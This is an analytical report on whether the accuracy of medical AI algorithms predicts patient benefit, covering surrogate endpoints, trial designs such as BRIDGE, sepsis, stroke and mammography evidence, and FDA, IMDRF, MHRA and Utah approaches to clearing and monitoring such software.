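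Companies usually specify how they will handle patients who drop out, but not how they will handle a missing day or a few missing hours of data. Patients forget to charge the device, or take it off when they feel worst. Suppose patients walk 4,000 steps on a good day and 1,000 on a bad day, and that 30 percent of days are bad. Their true average is 3,100. If the control patients wear the device on only half of their bad days, their recorded average is about 3,470. If a drug's side effects lead the treated patients to leave it off on every bad day, their recorded average is 4,000. The drug appears to add more than 500 steps a day although it has no effect on walking. Fisher advises companies to record who is missing data, when and why, and to specify in advance how they will test whether the gaps affect the result.

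Another mistake is choosing a measure because the device can produce it. The FDA wants evidence from patients that the measure matters to them and that the change the company is looking for is large enough to matter.

510(k) clearance doesn't make a device's output a valid trial endpoint, though companies often assume it does. Fisher said that "clearance and endpoint validity are separate regulatory questions," and a device doesn't need clearance for use in a trial. Clearance shows only that a device's readings are accurate for the use its maker described to the FDA. A company that wanted to use a cleared ECG algorithm's output as a drug trial's endpoint would still have to show the FDA that the output can support a conclusion about the drug in the patients it plans to study.

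## Testing whether an algorithm's accuracy predicts patient benefit

Researchers could test accuracy as a surrogate the way they tested blood pressure, by estimating its trial-level association with patients' health across many randomised trials of algorithms.

In such a trial, the treatment is the algorithm together with its workflow, meaning who sees the output, what score triggers an alert and what staff are supposed to do next. The control is the same care without the algorithm, so it has no AUC to compare. Chen and Oberst (2025) point out in *Just Trial Once* that the control arm's false alarm rate is also undefined if no alerts go off there.

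Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the clinicians' accuracy in both arms, as the MASAI trial did with radiologists who read mammograms with and without AI. They can also randomise hospitals to two versions of an algorithm, so that both arms have an AUC. It would be easier to plot each algorithm's published AUC against the benefit in its trial, but different hospitals measure AUC on different patients, and the same algorithm scores lower where the sick and the well are harder to tell apart.

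### Four candidate surrogates

| Measure | What it reflects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | How well the algorithm ranks cases above non-cases | The alert threshold and everything that happens after an alert |
| Sensitivity at a fixed threshold | The share of cases flagged | False alarms, and whether doctors already knew |
| Net benefit | Cases flagged, minus a penalty for false alarms | Whether doctors already knew, and whether anyone responds |
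| Time to correct treatment | Whether care changed | Whether patients recovered, and harm to those treated needlessly |

Net benefit combines hits and false alarms in one number:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true cases flagged, FP the number of false alarms and N the number of patients. The threshold probability, t, is the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would treat. A doctor who would treat at a 10 percent risk accepts nine needless treatments for every case treated, so each false alarm subtracts one ninth of a true case (0.1/0.9).

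The hypothetical sepsis algorithm flagged 400 patients with sepsis and 950 without it among 10,000 inpatients. If doctors would treat at a 10 percent risk of sepsis, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.095/9 = 0.029, equivalent to finding 294 cases with no false alarms. If they would treat only at a 20 percent risk, that number falls to 163. At 30 percent, the net benefit is slightly below zero, and the hospital would do better without the alarm.

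Net benefit improves on AUC because it accounts for the harm of false alarms. But a hospital can still calculate it from old records, and it fully counts the 200 flagged patients whom doctors were already treating. Without them, the net benefit at the 10 percent threshold drops from 294 cases to 94.

### Why nobody can estimate the R² yet

Calculating a trial-level R² requires a set of trials that report the same accuracy measure and the same outcome for the same kind of use. Company trials can't provide such a set, since only three of the 1,357 devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues examined had a registered trial with a patient-centred main outcome. The usual approximation for a correlation's confidence interval needs at least four trials.

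Adding university trials doesn't solve the problem, because accuracy and outcomes tend to be measured in different trials. In *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, Zah, Grbic and colleagues (2026) found 84 trials of AI-based health tools that measured clinical outcomes. Two thirds of the trials concerned metabolic, musculoskeletal or mental health disorders, and patients used many of the tools themselves, so much of this software probably has no diagnostic sensitivity to report. Zah and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice, 54 percent of which had diagnostic performance as their main endpoint.

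Trials in a single specialty are nearly as mixed. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* reviewed 31 randomised trials, with endpoints ranging from doctors' decisions to patients' behaviour. Most of the main endpoints were intermediate process measures, and only a quarter of the trials had a low risk of bias. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* covers ten studies. Two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither found a benefit. The ten studies tested different products at different stages, so they can't show whether better accuracy leads to better health.

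### Mammography, stroke triage and sepsis alerts

Mammography is closest to having enough trials. Screening programmes are large, they measure sensitivity in much the same way, and many record interval cancers. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, warns that interval cancer data can take years to collect. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report both numbers that the method needs, the change in sensitivity and the ratio of interval cancer rates in the MASAI trial. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 centimetres (38 against 48), but they didn't test whether that difference was statistically significant.

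MASAI supplies one point on the graph. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists two other prospective studies that compared how many cancers radiologists found with and without AI:

| Study | What the AI did | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas | 29 percent more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one of two radiologists | 4 percent more |
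| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Assisted a single radiologist | 14 percent more |

The review gives a pooled ratio of 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55) but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. Only MASAI randomised women. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists and AI read the same women's mammograms, so researchers had no separate control group in which to count later interval cancers.

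Even with twenty trials like MASAI, the association between sensitivity and interval cancers would be partly built in, because sensitivity in a screening trial is calculated using interval cancers. Time to progression in ovarian cancer had the same flaw, since it counted deaths. Interval cancers are also only a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer.

An update can raise an algorithm's accuracy without finding more of the cancers that radiologists miss. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara, the software that MASAI used, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. The AUC rose from 0.908 in the older version, which was the one in MASAI, to 0.928 in the newer one (p < 0.001). These are the shares of each kind of cancer to which the software gave its highest risk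 score:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists had found at screening | 87.1 percent | 93.5 percent |
| Interval cancers | 45.0 percent | 44.5 percent |

Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it. The improvement was therefore almost entirely in cancers that Norway's radiologists were finding anyway. The newer version might still help where one radiologist reads alone, because 23 of the 58 cancers that newly got the top score at screening had looked suspicious to only one of the two radiologists.

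The trials of stroke triage software are much smaller, but there is more evidence that faster care improves health. The software looks for a blockage in a large brain artery, which doctors can remove by threading a device through a blood vessel (thrombectomy). Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, introduced the software at four hospitals in random order. Among 243 patients treated with thrombectomy, the procedure began 11 minutes sooner with the software. According to *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, the odds of living independently after 90 days were 1.3 times as high with the software, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 4.0.

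That interval is too wide to show whether the software helped. A pooled analysis of five earlier thrombectomy trials estimated that about 25 more patients in every 1,000 regain independence for each 15 minutes saved. On that estimate, saving 11 minutes would let about 18 more in every 1,000 regain independence. If 46 percent of patients would otherwise do so, a trial would need about 12,000 patients in each arm to detect the difference.

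Sepsis alerts are furthest from having a usable set of trials. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies, of which only three measured more than accuracy, and only one of those was randomised. In that trial, at a hospital in Thailand, 68 percent of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 percent in the control group. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes another randomised trial, of an alert for septic shock. About 39 percent of patients got early treatment whether or not their doctors could see the alert, and the alert had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics.

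The accuracy figures for sepsis algorithms are not comparable either, because they depend heavily on whether researchers count late predictions. Researchers did count them for Epic's first model.

### How large a sepsis trial must be

In the invented hospital, the sepsis algorithm averted 3.2 deaths per 10,000 inpatients. If 2 percent of all inpatients die without the algorithm, 1.968 percent die with it. The usual formula for the number of patients in each arm, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, is

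n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two arms. With 0.02 and 0.01968, n is about 3 million.

Nearly all of those patients tell the researchers nothing about the algorithm, because it either doesn't flag them or flags them after doctors have started treatment. Their deaths only add random variation. The trial can shrink greatly if the software decides at the moment of a flag whether to show it to staff, and researchers randomise only flagged patients who are not yet on treatment:

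| Whom the trial randomises | Deaths without alerts | Deaths with alerts | Patients per arm | Admissions needed for both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inpatients | 2.00 percent | 1.97 percent | 3 million | 6 million |
| Flagged patients not yet treated, including false alarms | 5.13 percent | 4.85 percent | 96,000 | 1.7 million |
| Flagged patients not yet treated who really have sepsis | 20.0 percent | 18.4 percent | 9,500 | 950,000 |

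The smallest trial cannot be run, because nobody knows at the moment of the alert which patients have sepsis. Selecting them afterwards would bias the result, since the alert can affect who gets the diagnosis. The middle row assumes that falsely flagged patients die at the hospital's average rate and that the alerts neither help nor harm them. Including these patients makes the trial ten times as large, but it also allows researchers to count any deaths from needless treatment, which the smaller trial would miss.

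A trial with 1.7 million admissions is feasible. About 170 hospitals with 10,000 admissions each per year could finish it in a year, and more than 700 already use the second version of Epic's model. But it would give only one result. The trials that support using blood pressure as a surrogate had about 500,000 patients in total, while ten sepsis trials of this size would randomise almost 2 million.

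### Why algorithms are easier to test than drugs

An alert affects a patient only by changing what clinicians do. Researchers can therefore leave out patients whose care the alert could not have changed, as in the smaller sepsis trials. Two versions of an algorithm should have the same effect on any patient for whom they produce the same output, if clinicians respond to both in the same way.

Researchers can also run a new version of an algorithm on the scans or records from an old trial, if they kept the ones it needs, and find out within hours which patients it would have flagged. They can't find out how those patients would have responded to a new blood pressure drug.

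### The BRIDGE design

Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, combine these two advantages in a design called BRIDGE. It starts from a finished trial of an older model, in which researchers randomised the patients whom the model had flagged either to an intervention, such as an extra scan, or to standard care. To test a newer model, researchers take these steps:

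1. They run the new model on the patients of the old trial.
2. They keep the records of patients whom both models flag (the concordant group) and discard those whom only the old model flagged.
3. They recruit new patients whom only the new model flags (the discordant group), and randomise them as usual. If the old trial doesn't supply enough concordant patients, they recruit more of those too.
4. They average the effects in the two groups, weighted by the size of each group among the patients whom the new model flags.

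In symbols, the effect is

Δ = CR × (effect in concordant patients) + (1 − CR) × (effect in discordant patients)

where CR, the concordance rate, is the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flagged. If CR is 0.6, and the intervention cuts deaths by 2 points in concordant patients and 0.5 points in discordant ones, Δ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 points.

If both trials have the same planned size, N, and both models flag the same number of patients, the second trial needs only N × (1 − CR) new patients, where CR is the share of the new model's high-risk group that the earlier model also flagged. Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial that used Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms, to decide which women get an extra MRI scan. They assumed that 2 percent of high-risk women would develop advanced cancer within three years and that MRI would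 cut that rate by 30 percent. An ordinary trial would need 20,392 women. An earlier model from the same team had flagged 46.6 percent of Mirai's high-risk group, so the researchers could reuse 9,503 records and recruit only 10,889 women. At $1,500 a scan, that would save about $2.9 million.

How much a trial can save depends on how similar the models are. These are the shares of the new model's riskiest 5 percent that the older model also put in its riskiest 5 percent:

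| Use | Older and newer model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Predicts breast density; predicts cancer | 2.5 percent |
| Breast cancer | Both predict cancer | 46.6 percent |
| Heart disease | Predicts long-term cardiovascular death; predicts serious cardiac events within 90 days | 14.2 percent |
| Heart disease | Both predict serious cardiac events within 90 days | 49.6 percent |
| Sepsis | Same type of model; the newer one also uses age, sex, height and weight | 64.8 percent |

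For these models, having the same prediction target mattered far more than having the same type of input. Even an ordinary update to a sepsis model changed about a third of the flagged group, so a company can't assume that a new version will flag much the same patients.

With BRIDGE, researchers determine directly which patients the new model flags, instead of using accuracy as a surrogate and having to ask whether a higher AUC means fewer deaths. BRIDGE saves more money than time because newly recruited women still need three years of follow-up.

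Reusing records is safe only if the old patients are like the new ones. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for comparing the two trials' patients, outcome definitions, interventions and workflows. For example, if doctors now offer more high-risk women tamoxifen, a drug that prevents some breast cancers, fewer women in a new trial will develop cancer than researchers would expect from the old records.

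The checklist does not cover a further risk. Companies are more likely to develop a successor to a model whose trial succeeded, and some trials succeed partly by luck. If the successor's trial reuses records from a lucky trial, the same luck inflates its result.

### When clinicians trust one version more than another

BRIDGE assumes that a flag has the same effect whichever version produces it. Chen and Oberst drop that assumption, because nurses who have dealt with many false alarms may ignore a correct one. Their method uses the old trial alone to calculate the best and worst effect that a new version could have, and it treats three groups of patients differently:

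- If the new version gives no alert, the researchers use the outcomes of similar patients who had no alert in the old trial.
- If both versions give an alert and the new one is more accurate, the old outcomes set a lower limit, on the assumption that an alert from a more reliable system does patients no less good.
- If only the new version gives an alert, and no version in the old trial ever alerted staff to such patients, the researchers have no evidence and must allow for anything from the worst outcome to the best.

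A company that raises the alert threshold can therefore learn much more from its old trial than one that lowers it. Chen and Oberst recommend including at least two versions of the algorithm in the original trial. Researchers can then check whether patients who get the same output from both versions fare as the method assumes. Such a trial would also give both arms an accuracy figure, which is required to test accuracy as a surrogate.

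Their simulation shows how a more accurate model can lead to fewer patients surviving. It has four groups of patients. An alert raises survival by only about 10 percentage points in the group most likely to fall ill, because doctors are already watching those patients, and by about 50 points in the other three. One model alerts doctors to the two groups at highest risk. It predicts the illness correctly in 62.5 percent of patients, and 48 percent survive. Another alerts doctors to the three groups that benefit most. It is right in only 47.5 percent of patients, but 71 percent survive. The numbers are invented and extreme, but the mechanism is plausible, since Epic's first sepsis model mostly flagged patients whose doctors had already noticed the problem.

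### Why algorithms are harder to test than drugs

A pill is the same in every hospital, but hospitals respond differently to alerts from the same score. RWJBarnabas sent high scores on Epic's Deterioration Index to rapid response teams, while in another study described in the nursing review, the same index prompted a nurse and a doctor to meet about the patient.

Such differences can hide the value of accuracy. Take nine hospitals with sepsis algorithms whose sensitivity is 70, 80 or 90 percent, and whose staff act on 20, 40 or 60 percent of the flags that tell them something new. Everything else is as in the earlier example. These are the deaths averted per 10,000 inpatients:

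| Sensitivity | Staff act on 20 percent | Staff act on 40 percent | Staff act on 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 80 percent | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Higher sensitivity saves lives in every column. But across the nine hospitals, sensitivity accounts for only 6 percent of the variation in deaths averted (R² = 0.06), while the share of flags acted on accounts for 93 percent. A regulator who saw the first figure would reject sensitivity as a surrogate, although it would predict benefit perfectly among hospitals that acted on the same share of flags. The remedy is to include the workflow in the context of use and pool only trials with similar workflows, but this leaves even fewer trials in each group.

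Algorithms also change faster than trials can test them. A newer version of Transpara went on sale in December 2024, about a year before MASAI's results on interval cancers appeared. A hospital buying the software when those results came out might have got a version the trial had not tested.

Some systems have no single accuracy figure. *Augmentation or erosion?* separates tasks in which software flags something in an image from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician has to turn scattered information into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. An AUC requires a score for each patient and a yes-or-no answer to compare it with. Neither is available when a chatbot advises a doctor on possible diagnoses and next steps. Researchers can have experts mark the chatbot's answers, as in the GPT-4 experiment with written cases, but the marks depend on the cases and the examiners. For these systems,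 only measures of what happened to patients' care and health would be comparable between trials.

### Whether process measures are better surrogates

If so much depends on the response, it seems better to measure the response. Time to treatment can be recorded in both arms of a trial, even when the control arm has no algorithm, and it changes only if somebody acts. In the nine hospitals, the number of patients treated sooner would have an R² of 1, but only because the example assumes that earlier treatment always cuts the risk of death by the same amount.

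Real process measures are less reliable, particularly those far from the treatment itself. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* compared stroke patients before and after a hospital began using software with a sensitivity of 96 percent. Radiologists' reports came in 22 minutes instead of 31, which would have counted as a success if report time were the surrogate, but patients were not treated any sooner. After adjustment, those treated before the software arrived left hospital with milder symptoms than those treated afterward, although only 105 patients in the study were treated.

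Measuring several time intervals also makes it easier to find a favourable one. In *CATalyze-AI*, a before-and-after study of 265 stroke patients, the main measure was the time from arrival at a local hospital to the request for a transfer, and it did not change. The time from the scan to that request fell by 7 minutes, and the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 31 minutes. Of the three, the time to thrombectomy matters most to the patient, but it was a secondary measure, and the study was not randomised.

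Even the evidence that faster thrombectomy helps comes largely from comparing patients treated sooner with patients treated later in the same trials. Nobody randomised them to a delay, and patients who reach treatment quickly may differ in other ways. This is an individual-level association, though it is strong and has an obvious mechanism, since brain tissue dies while the artery is blocked.

A more serious weakness of time to antibiotics in sepsis is that trials usually measure it only in patients who turn out to have sepsis, so it doesn't capture harm to patients who were falsely flagged. An algorithm that led doctors to give everyone antibiotics on arrival would score very well. Researchers would also need to count antibiotics given to patients without sepsis, just as net benefit adjusts accuracy for false positives.

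*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rejects process surrogates as the main endpoint and calls for trials large enough to detect a difference in deaths, or in deaths and organ damage combined. That standard is right for sepsis and general deterioration alerts, where it is unclear which action helps. It is too strict for stroke, where thrombectomy is a proven treatment and a trial measuring independence after 90 days would need about 24,000 patients. Time to treatment is a better surrogate than AUC wherever the treatment is proven and delay is known to do harm. Accuracy is still useful as an early check, because an algorithm that can't find the cases won't speed up their treatment.

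Hospital records could add to the evidence from trials. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol for an ideal randomised trial and then imitate it with existing records, including the exact moment each patient would have entered the trial. Emulation is cheaper than a trial and could cover many more hospitals, but it can't fully remove differences between patients whose doctors responded to an alert and those whose doctors did not.

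### A public table of measures for algorithms

A public table for algorithms would need more columns than the FDA's table of surrogates for drugs, because the same measure can be informative in one workflow and useless in another. *Expert advice on criteria for the regulatory evaluation of ML and AI* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2023), written for a European project on evidence for medical devices, lists what a manufacturer should specify about an AI tool, including its medical purpose, the condition and patients, its inputs and outputs, how it fits into the workflow, who uses it, and how its use may drift over time. These could be columns, with others for the evidence that the FDA's table leaves out.

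An entry for stroke triage might look like this:

| Column | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and input | Flags a suspected blockage of a large brain artery on a CT scan |
| Patients and setting | Adults with a suspected stroke, in hospitals that perform thrombectomy |
| Workflow | Alert goes to the stroke team, and a specialist decides on treatment |
| Accepted measure | Time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy |
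| Outcome it predicts | Living independently after 90 days |
| Trial evidence for algorithms | One randomised trial with 243 patients: 11 minutes saved, effect on independence unclear |
| Other evidence | Earlier thrombectomy trials, in which patients treated sooner recovered better |
| Smallest effect that predicts a benefit | Not yet known |
| Versions covered | The version in the trial, and later ones that flag nearly the same patients |
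| Status | Reasonably likely to predict benefit |

The column for the smallest effect would contain the surrogate threshold effect, which researchers could calculate only after several more trials. For the versions column, regulators would have to choose a minimum overlap for each use. Nercessian and colleagues measured overlap to plan trials, not to decide when a new version is similar enough to need no trial.

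Sensitivity in breast screening would be a weaker entry. MASAI is the only randomised trial to report interval cancers, and Larsen and colleagues found that better accuracy did not identify more of these cancers. On present evidence, sensitivity is a candidate surrogate. For sepsis alerts, no accuracy measure would qualify even as reasonably likely to predict patient benefit.

The evidence columns would be easier to fill in if trials reported their surrogates clearly. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* is a checklist for trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. It responds to calls for researchers to state explicitly that the outcome is a surrogate and explain why they chose it. Researchers who followed it in a trial of an algorithm would have to name the outcome that their accuracy or time measure is supposed to predict. If they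 also recorded that outcome, even in a trial too small to settle the question, they would add a point to the graph.

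## Clearing an algorithm first and confirming benefit later

The FDA could treat accuracy as it treats a reasonably likely surrogate for drugs, by clearing an algorithm on its accuracy and then requiring a trial that measures patients' health. Devices have no such route. Accelerated approval lets the FDA make the trial a condition of approval and withdraw the drug if the trial fails, but a 510(k) clearance gives it neither power. The clearance is a finding that a device is equivalent to its predicate, and that finding would still hold if a trial showed that neither device helps patients.

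### What the FDA can require after clearance

The FDA does have some tools for devices that are already on sale:

| Tool | What the FDA can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Special controls | Set rules for a whole category of class II devices, which can include testing, labelling and surveillance after sale | The rules mostly concern accuracy and labelling, and the FDA would have to amend them category by category |
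| Surveillance order (section 522) | Order a maker to collect data on a device | Ordinary software for adults qualifies only if a failure could seriously harm patients |
| Conditions on premarket approval | Require further studies, and withdraw the approval if the company doesn't run them | Only about 1 percent of AI devices have taken this route |
| Recall | Ask a company to correct or remove a device, or order it to if the device could cause serious harm or death | Software that works as described but helps nobody gives no grounds for a recall |

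Special controls come closest to accelerated approval. They apply to every device in a category, so the FDA could arguably use them to make all makers of sepsis alarms run or join an outcome trial. No company would then have to pay for a trial that its competitors could skip. But the FDA writes these rules when it creates a category, and most AI devices enter categories that already exist.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, reports that the FDA considers its section 522 authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more. The condition that best fits an algorithm is the risk of serious harm. A stroke alarm would probably meet it, but software that sorts a radiologist's routine work might not. Even when the condition is met, the maker has up to 15 months to begin collecting data, and the FDA can usually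 require no more than three years of data.

All of these tools except special controls work best when a device causes harm that somebody notices, such as an alarm malfunction that a nurse can report. Nobody can report a death that a better alarm would have prevented.

### Change control plans

The December 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval also let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan lists the updates that the company may make later without a new submission. For the software that marks suspected collapsed lungs, a plan might have three parts:

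1. **The changes.** The company will retrain the software once a year on new X-rays, and will not change its inputs or its intended use.
2. **The test.** The company will try each new version on 1,000 X-rays from five hospitals that supplied no training data. It will release the version only if the lower confidence limit for sensitivity is above 80 percent and specificity is at most 2 points below that of the version the FDA cleared.
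3. **The risks.** Retraining on images from newer scanners could make the software worse on older ones, so the company will also report results for each type of scanner.

A version that passes can go straight to hospitals. If it fails, the company keeps the old version or makes a new submission. Comparing each version with the FDA-cleared one, not just the previous one, stops small losses from adding up as they can along a chain of predicates. Without a plan, the company needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and clearance typically takes about five months.

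Almarie and colleagues found a plan in the FDA's summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The share of devices with a plan may have risen since, because the FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI only in December 2024.

Change control plans make updates faster but do not confirm a benefit, since a company can meet every criterion in its plan without knowing any patient's outcome. A plan could, however, tie updates to evidence about outcomes. If an outcome trial had tested the first version, the plan could require each later version to flag at least, say, 90 percent of the same patients when the company runs it on the trial's stored records. A version that flagged a very different group would need a new trial, though a smaller one if it reused the old records.

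### Updates and drift

Companies update software faster than trials can test it, so the results of a confirmatory trial will often apply to an old version. A company with a disappointing result can always reply that the current version is better, and it may be right. Genentech and the maker of Makena also argued that their failed trials had tested the wrong thing, but neither could claim to have changed the drug.

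An algorithm's performance can also drift without any update. The causes include changes in the patients, in how clinicians treat them and in the data that reach the model, according to *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules. A device built on another company's general-purpose model can also get worse when that company changes the model. Some drugs lose their effect over time too, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant, but most do not.

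Drift is hard for one hospital to detect. If an alarm's sensitivity fell from 80 to 70 percent, a hospital would need about 140 sepsis cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance. A hospital with 500 cases a year would reach that number in a little over three months, but one with 50 would need nearly three years. Ten of the smaller hospitals would detect the change as quickly as the larger one if they pooled their cases.

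An alarm that lets staff prevent deteriorations can look less accurate as a result, so a fall in sensitivity doesn't always mean the software has become worse. A monitoring system that switched off every algorithm with falling sensitivity would therefore sometimes switch off useful ones, unless hospitals occasionally withheld alerts for a random group of patients.

### The three-phase proposal

Abulibdeh and colleagues, whose audit found hardly any outcome trials of cleared devices, want requirements that increase in stages, as they do for drugs:

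| Phase | Timing | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before clearance | Validation on stored data from diverse patients, with results that report their demographics |
| 1 | Around clearance | A prospective study of at least 500 patients in real clinical workflows, measuring safety and usability |
| 2 | After clearance | A trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, measuring patient-centred outcomes and reporting results for subgroups |

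They also want companies to publicly register every evaluation before it starts, so that poor results can't disappear. Registration would be cheap and would show how many outcome trials companies start and abandon.

Their reason for the 500-patient minimum is that about three quarters of the registered trials they found were smaller. This shows that the rule would change what companies do, but not that 500 is the right number. If 2 percent of the patients have the condition, a study of 500 will include about ten cases. A study of that size may be enough to find out whether staff can use the software, but ten cases are far too few to estimate its sensitivity.

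The minimum of 2,000 patients is a bigger problem. With 1,000 patients in each arm, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20 to about 15 percent. In a subgroup with a quarter of the patients, the rate would have to fall to 11 percent for the same chance of detection. Few alerts could have such large effects. It took a trial of almost 16,000 patients to show that the ECG warning reduced deaths. If the FDA required a trial of 2,000, many useful algorithms would fail, and the agency would have to decide what to do about results that neither confirm nor rule out a benefit.

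A trial of 2,000 patients would be more than large enough to measure time to treatment, which is a good surrogate in stroke, but Abulibdeh and colleagues would not accept this as a patient-centred outcome. They also want the FDA to require companies to register prospective trials of all class II and class III AI devices before clearance. If each of the 331 AI devices authorised in 2025 needed both studies, companies would have to recruit more than 800,000 patients, some of them to test software that only organises scans. Limiting the rule to software that detects, predicts or recommends something would make it much more practical.

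### Surveillance of unpredictable devices

Coleman and Pencina want to avoid this kind of burden by concentrating on devices that are both unpredictable and risky. By unpredictable, they mean that a device may give different outputs for identical inputs. They would leave other devices to the FDA's existing processes and divide the risky, unpredictable ones into two groups:

- **Devices that keep learning after sale.** The maker would periodically repeat the tests from its original submission. The intervals would lengthen for devices that remained stable.
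- **Devices with randomness built in, such as many language models.** Hospitals would monitor wrong outputs, safety events and signs of decline, mostly through their electronic records.

Hospitals using the same device would pool anonymised results in a shared registry, which would alert the FDA and the manufacturer when it detected a problem. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because small hospitals see too few cases to detect drift alone.

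The proposal's main weakness is its definition of unpredictability. Epic's first sepsis model was a fixed formula that always gave the same score for the same data. It missed most sepsis cases, but it would not have qualified for extra surveillance under this proposal because its output was predictable. A fixed algorithm that became less accurate because a hospital's patients had changed would not have qualified either.

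Repeating the original tests can't detect that kind of decline either, because the test data stay the same while the patients change. Coleman and Pencina allow hospitals to add their own data, which matters more than they suggest. Their proposal tests whether a device still performs as it did, so a device that never helped anyone would pass if its performance stayed stable.

Participation would be voluntary, but Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join for fear of lawsuits. In American law, a manufacturer can often avoid liability by showing that a doctor knew the risks and chose the product, and the two argue that this defence fails for software too complex for a doctor to assess. The threat of lawsuits gives companies an incentive to prevent injuries, but a company whose software neither helps nor harms patients faces little legal risk.

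### The international draft and the AI Airlock

The IMDRF draft, published in April 2026, describes a software rollout that resembles a staged trial. A manufacturer releases the device at a few sites, checks for safety problems and differences in performance, and then expands. The manufacturer records which version each site uses so that it can return to an earlier one. It also decides in advance which results will trigger an investigation, such as a sustained fall in an important measure or a gap between groups of patients. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance, so no company has to follow it.

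A phased release would also allow a randomised trial at little extra cost, if the manufacturer chose at random which hospitals went first. The draft doesn't include this. It describes accuracy and clinical usefulness as the natural focus for diagnostic software, and improved outcomes as the focus for devices that treat patients, such as automated insulin pumps. Countries that followed the draft would monitor algorithms much better, but for most algorithms they still wouldn't know whether patients benefited.

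It also points out that the manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring, but the hospitals have most of the data. A drug company can pay for a trial and collect the results itself, while a software company may depend on customers who have no duty to share their records.

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is working on similar questions through the AI Airlock, a programme in which it examines difficult cases with companies. In February 2026 it held a workshop on AI that analyses patient samples, including a product that reads routine slides of bowel tumours to identify a genetic feature that affects treatment. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the participants' views, which are not MHRA policy. Participants wanted agreed thresholds for acceptable drift and a common definition of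 the significant changes that send a company back to the regulator. They also wanted independent organisations to hold the test data, because a company that tests its own updates has an interest in the result.

The participants agreed that a change would probably be significant if it altered clinical outcomes. This test is sensible in principle, but nobody can apply it to an update without measuring those outcomes. The participants also noted that when software and a pathologist disagree, finding out which was right may take years of follow-up. This problem will matter more as software becomes more accurate than the doctors who provide the reference answers.

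### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has begun to release software in stages. A state office can relax particular state rules for one AI product for a limited time, and on 5 October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began using its app to prescribe acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app chooses from a fixed set of treatments applied to the skin, based on photographs of the patient's face and answers about their health. It doesn't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

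| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Review the decisions every day, after the app has issued the prescriptions |
| 3 | All later patients | Review a sample every week |

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months. It bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the app's outputs or suggesting that the state endorses the product. These conditions are stricter than those the FDA attaches to most algorithms.

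The physicians' reviews measure whether a doctor would approve what the app prescribed. Nolla says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. Agreement measures accuracy against the doctor's opinion, and in the first stage it may overstate accuracy because people tend to go along with a recommendation they have already seen. The samples are also small. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and if they find none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6 percent.

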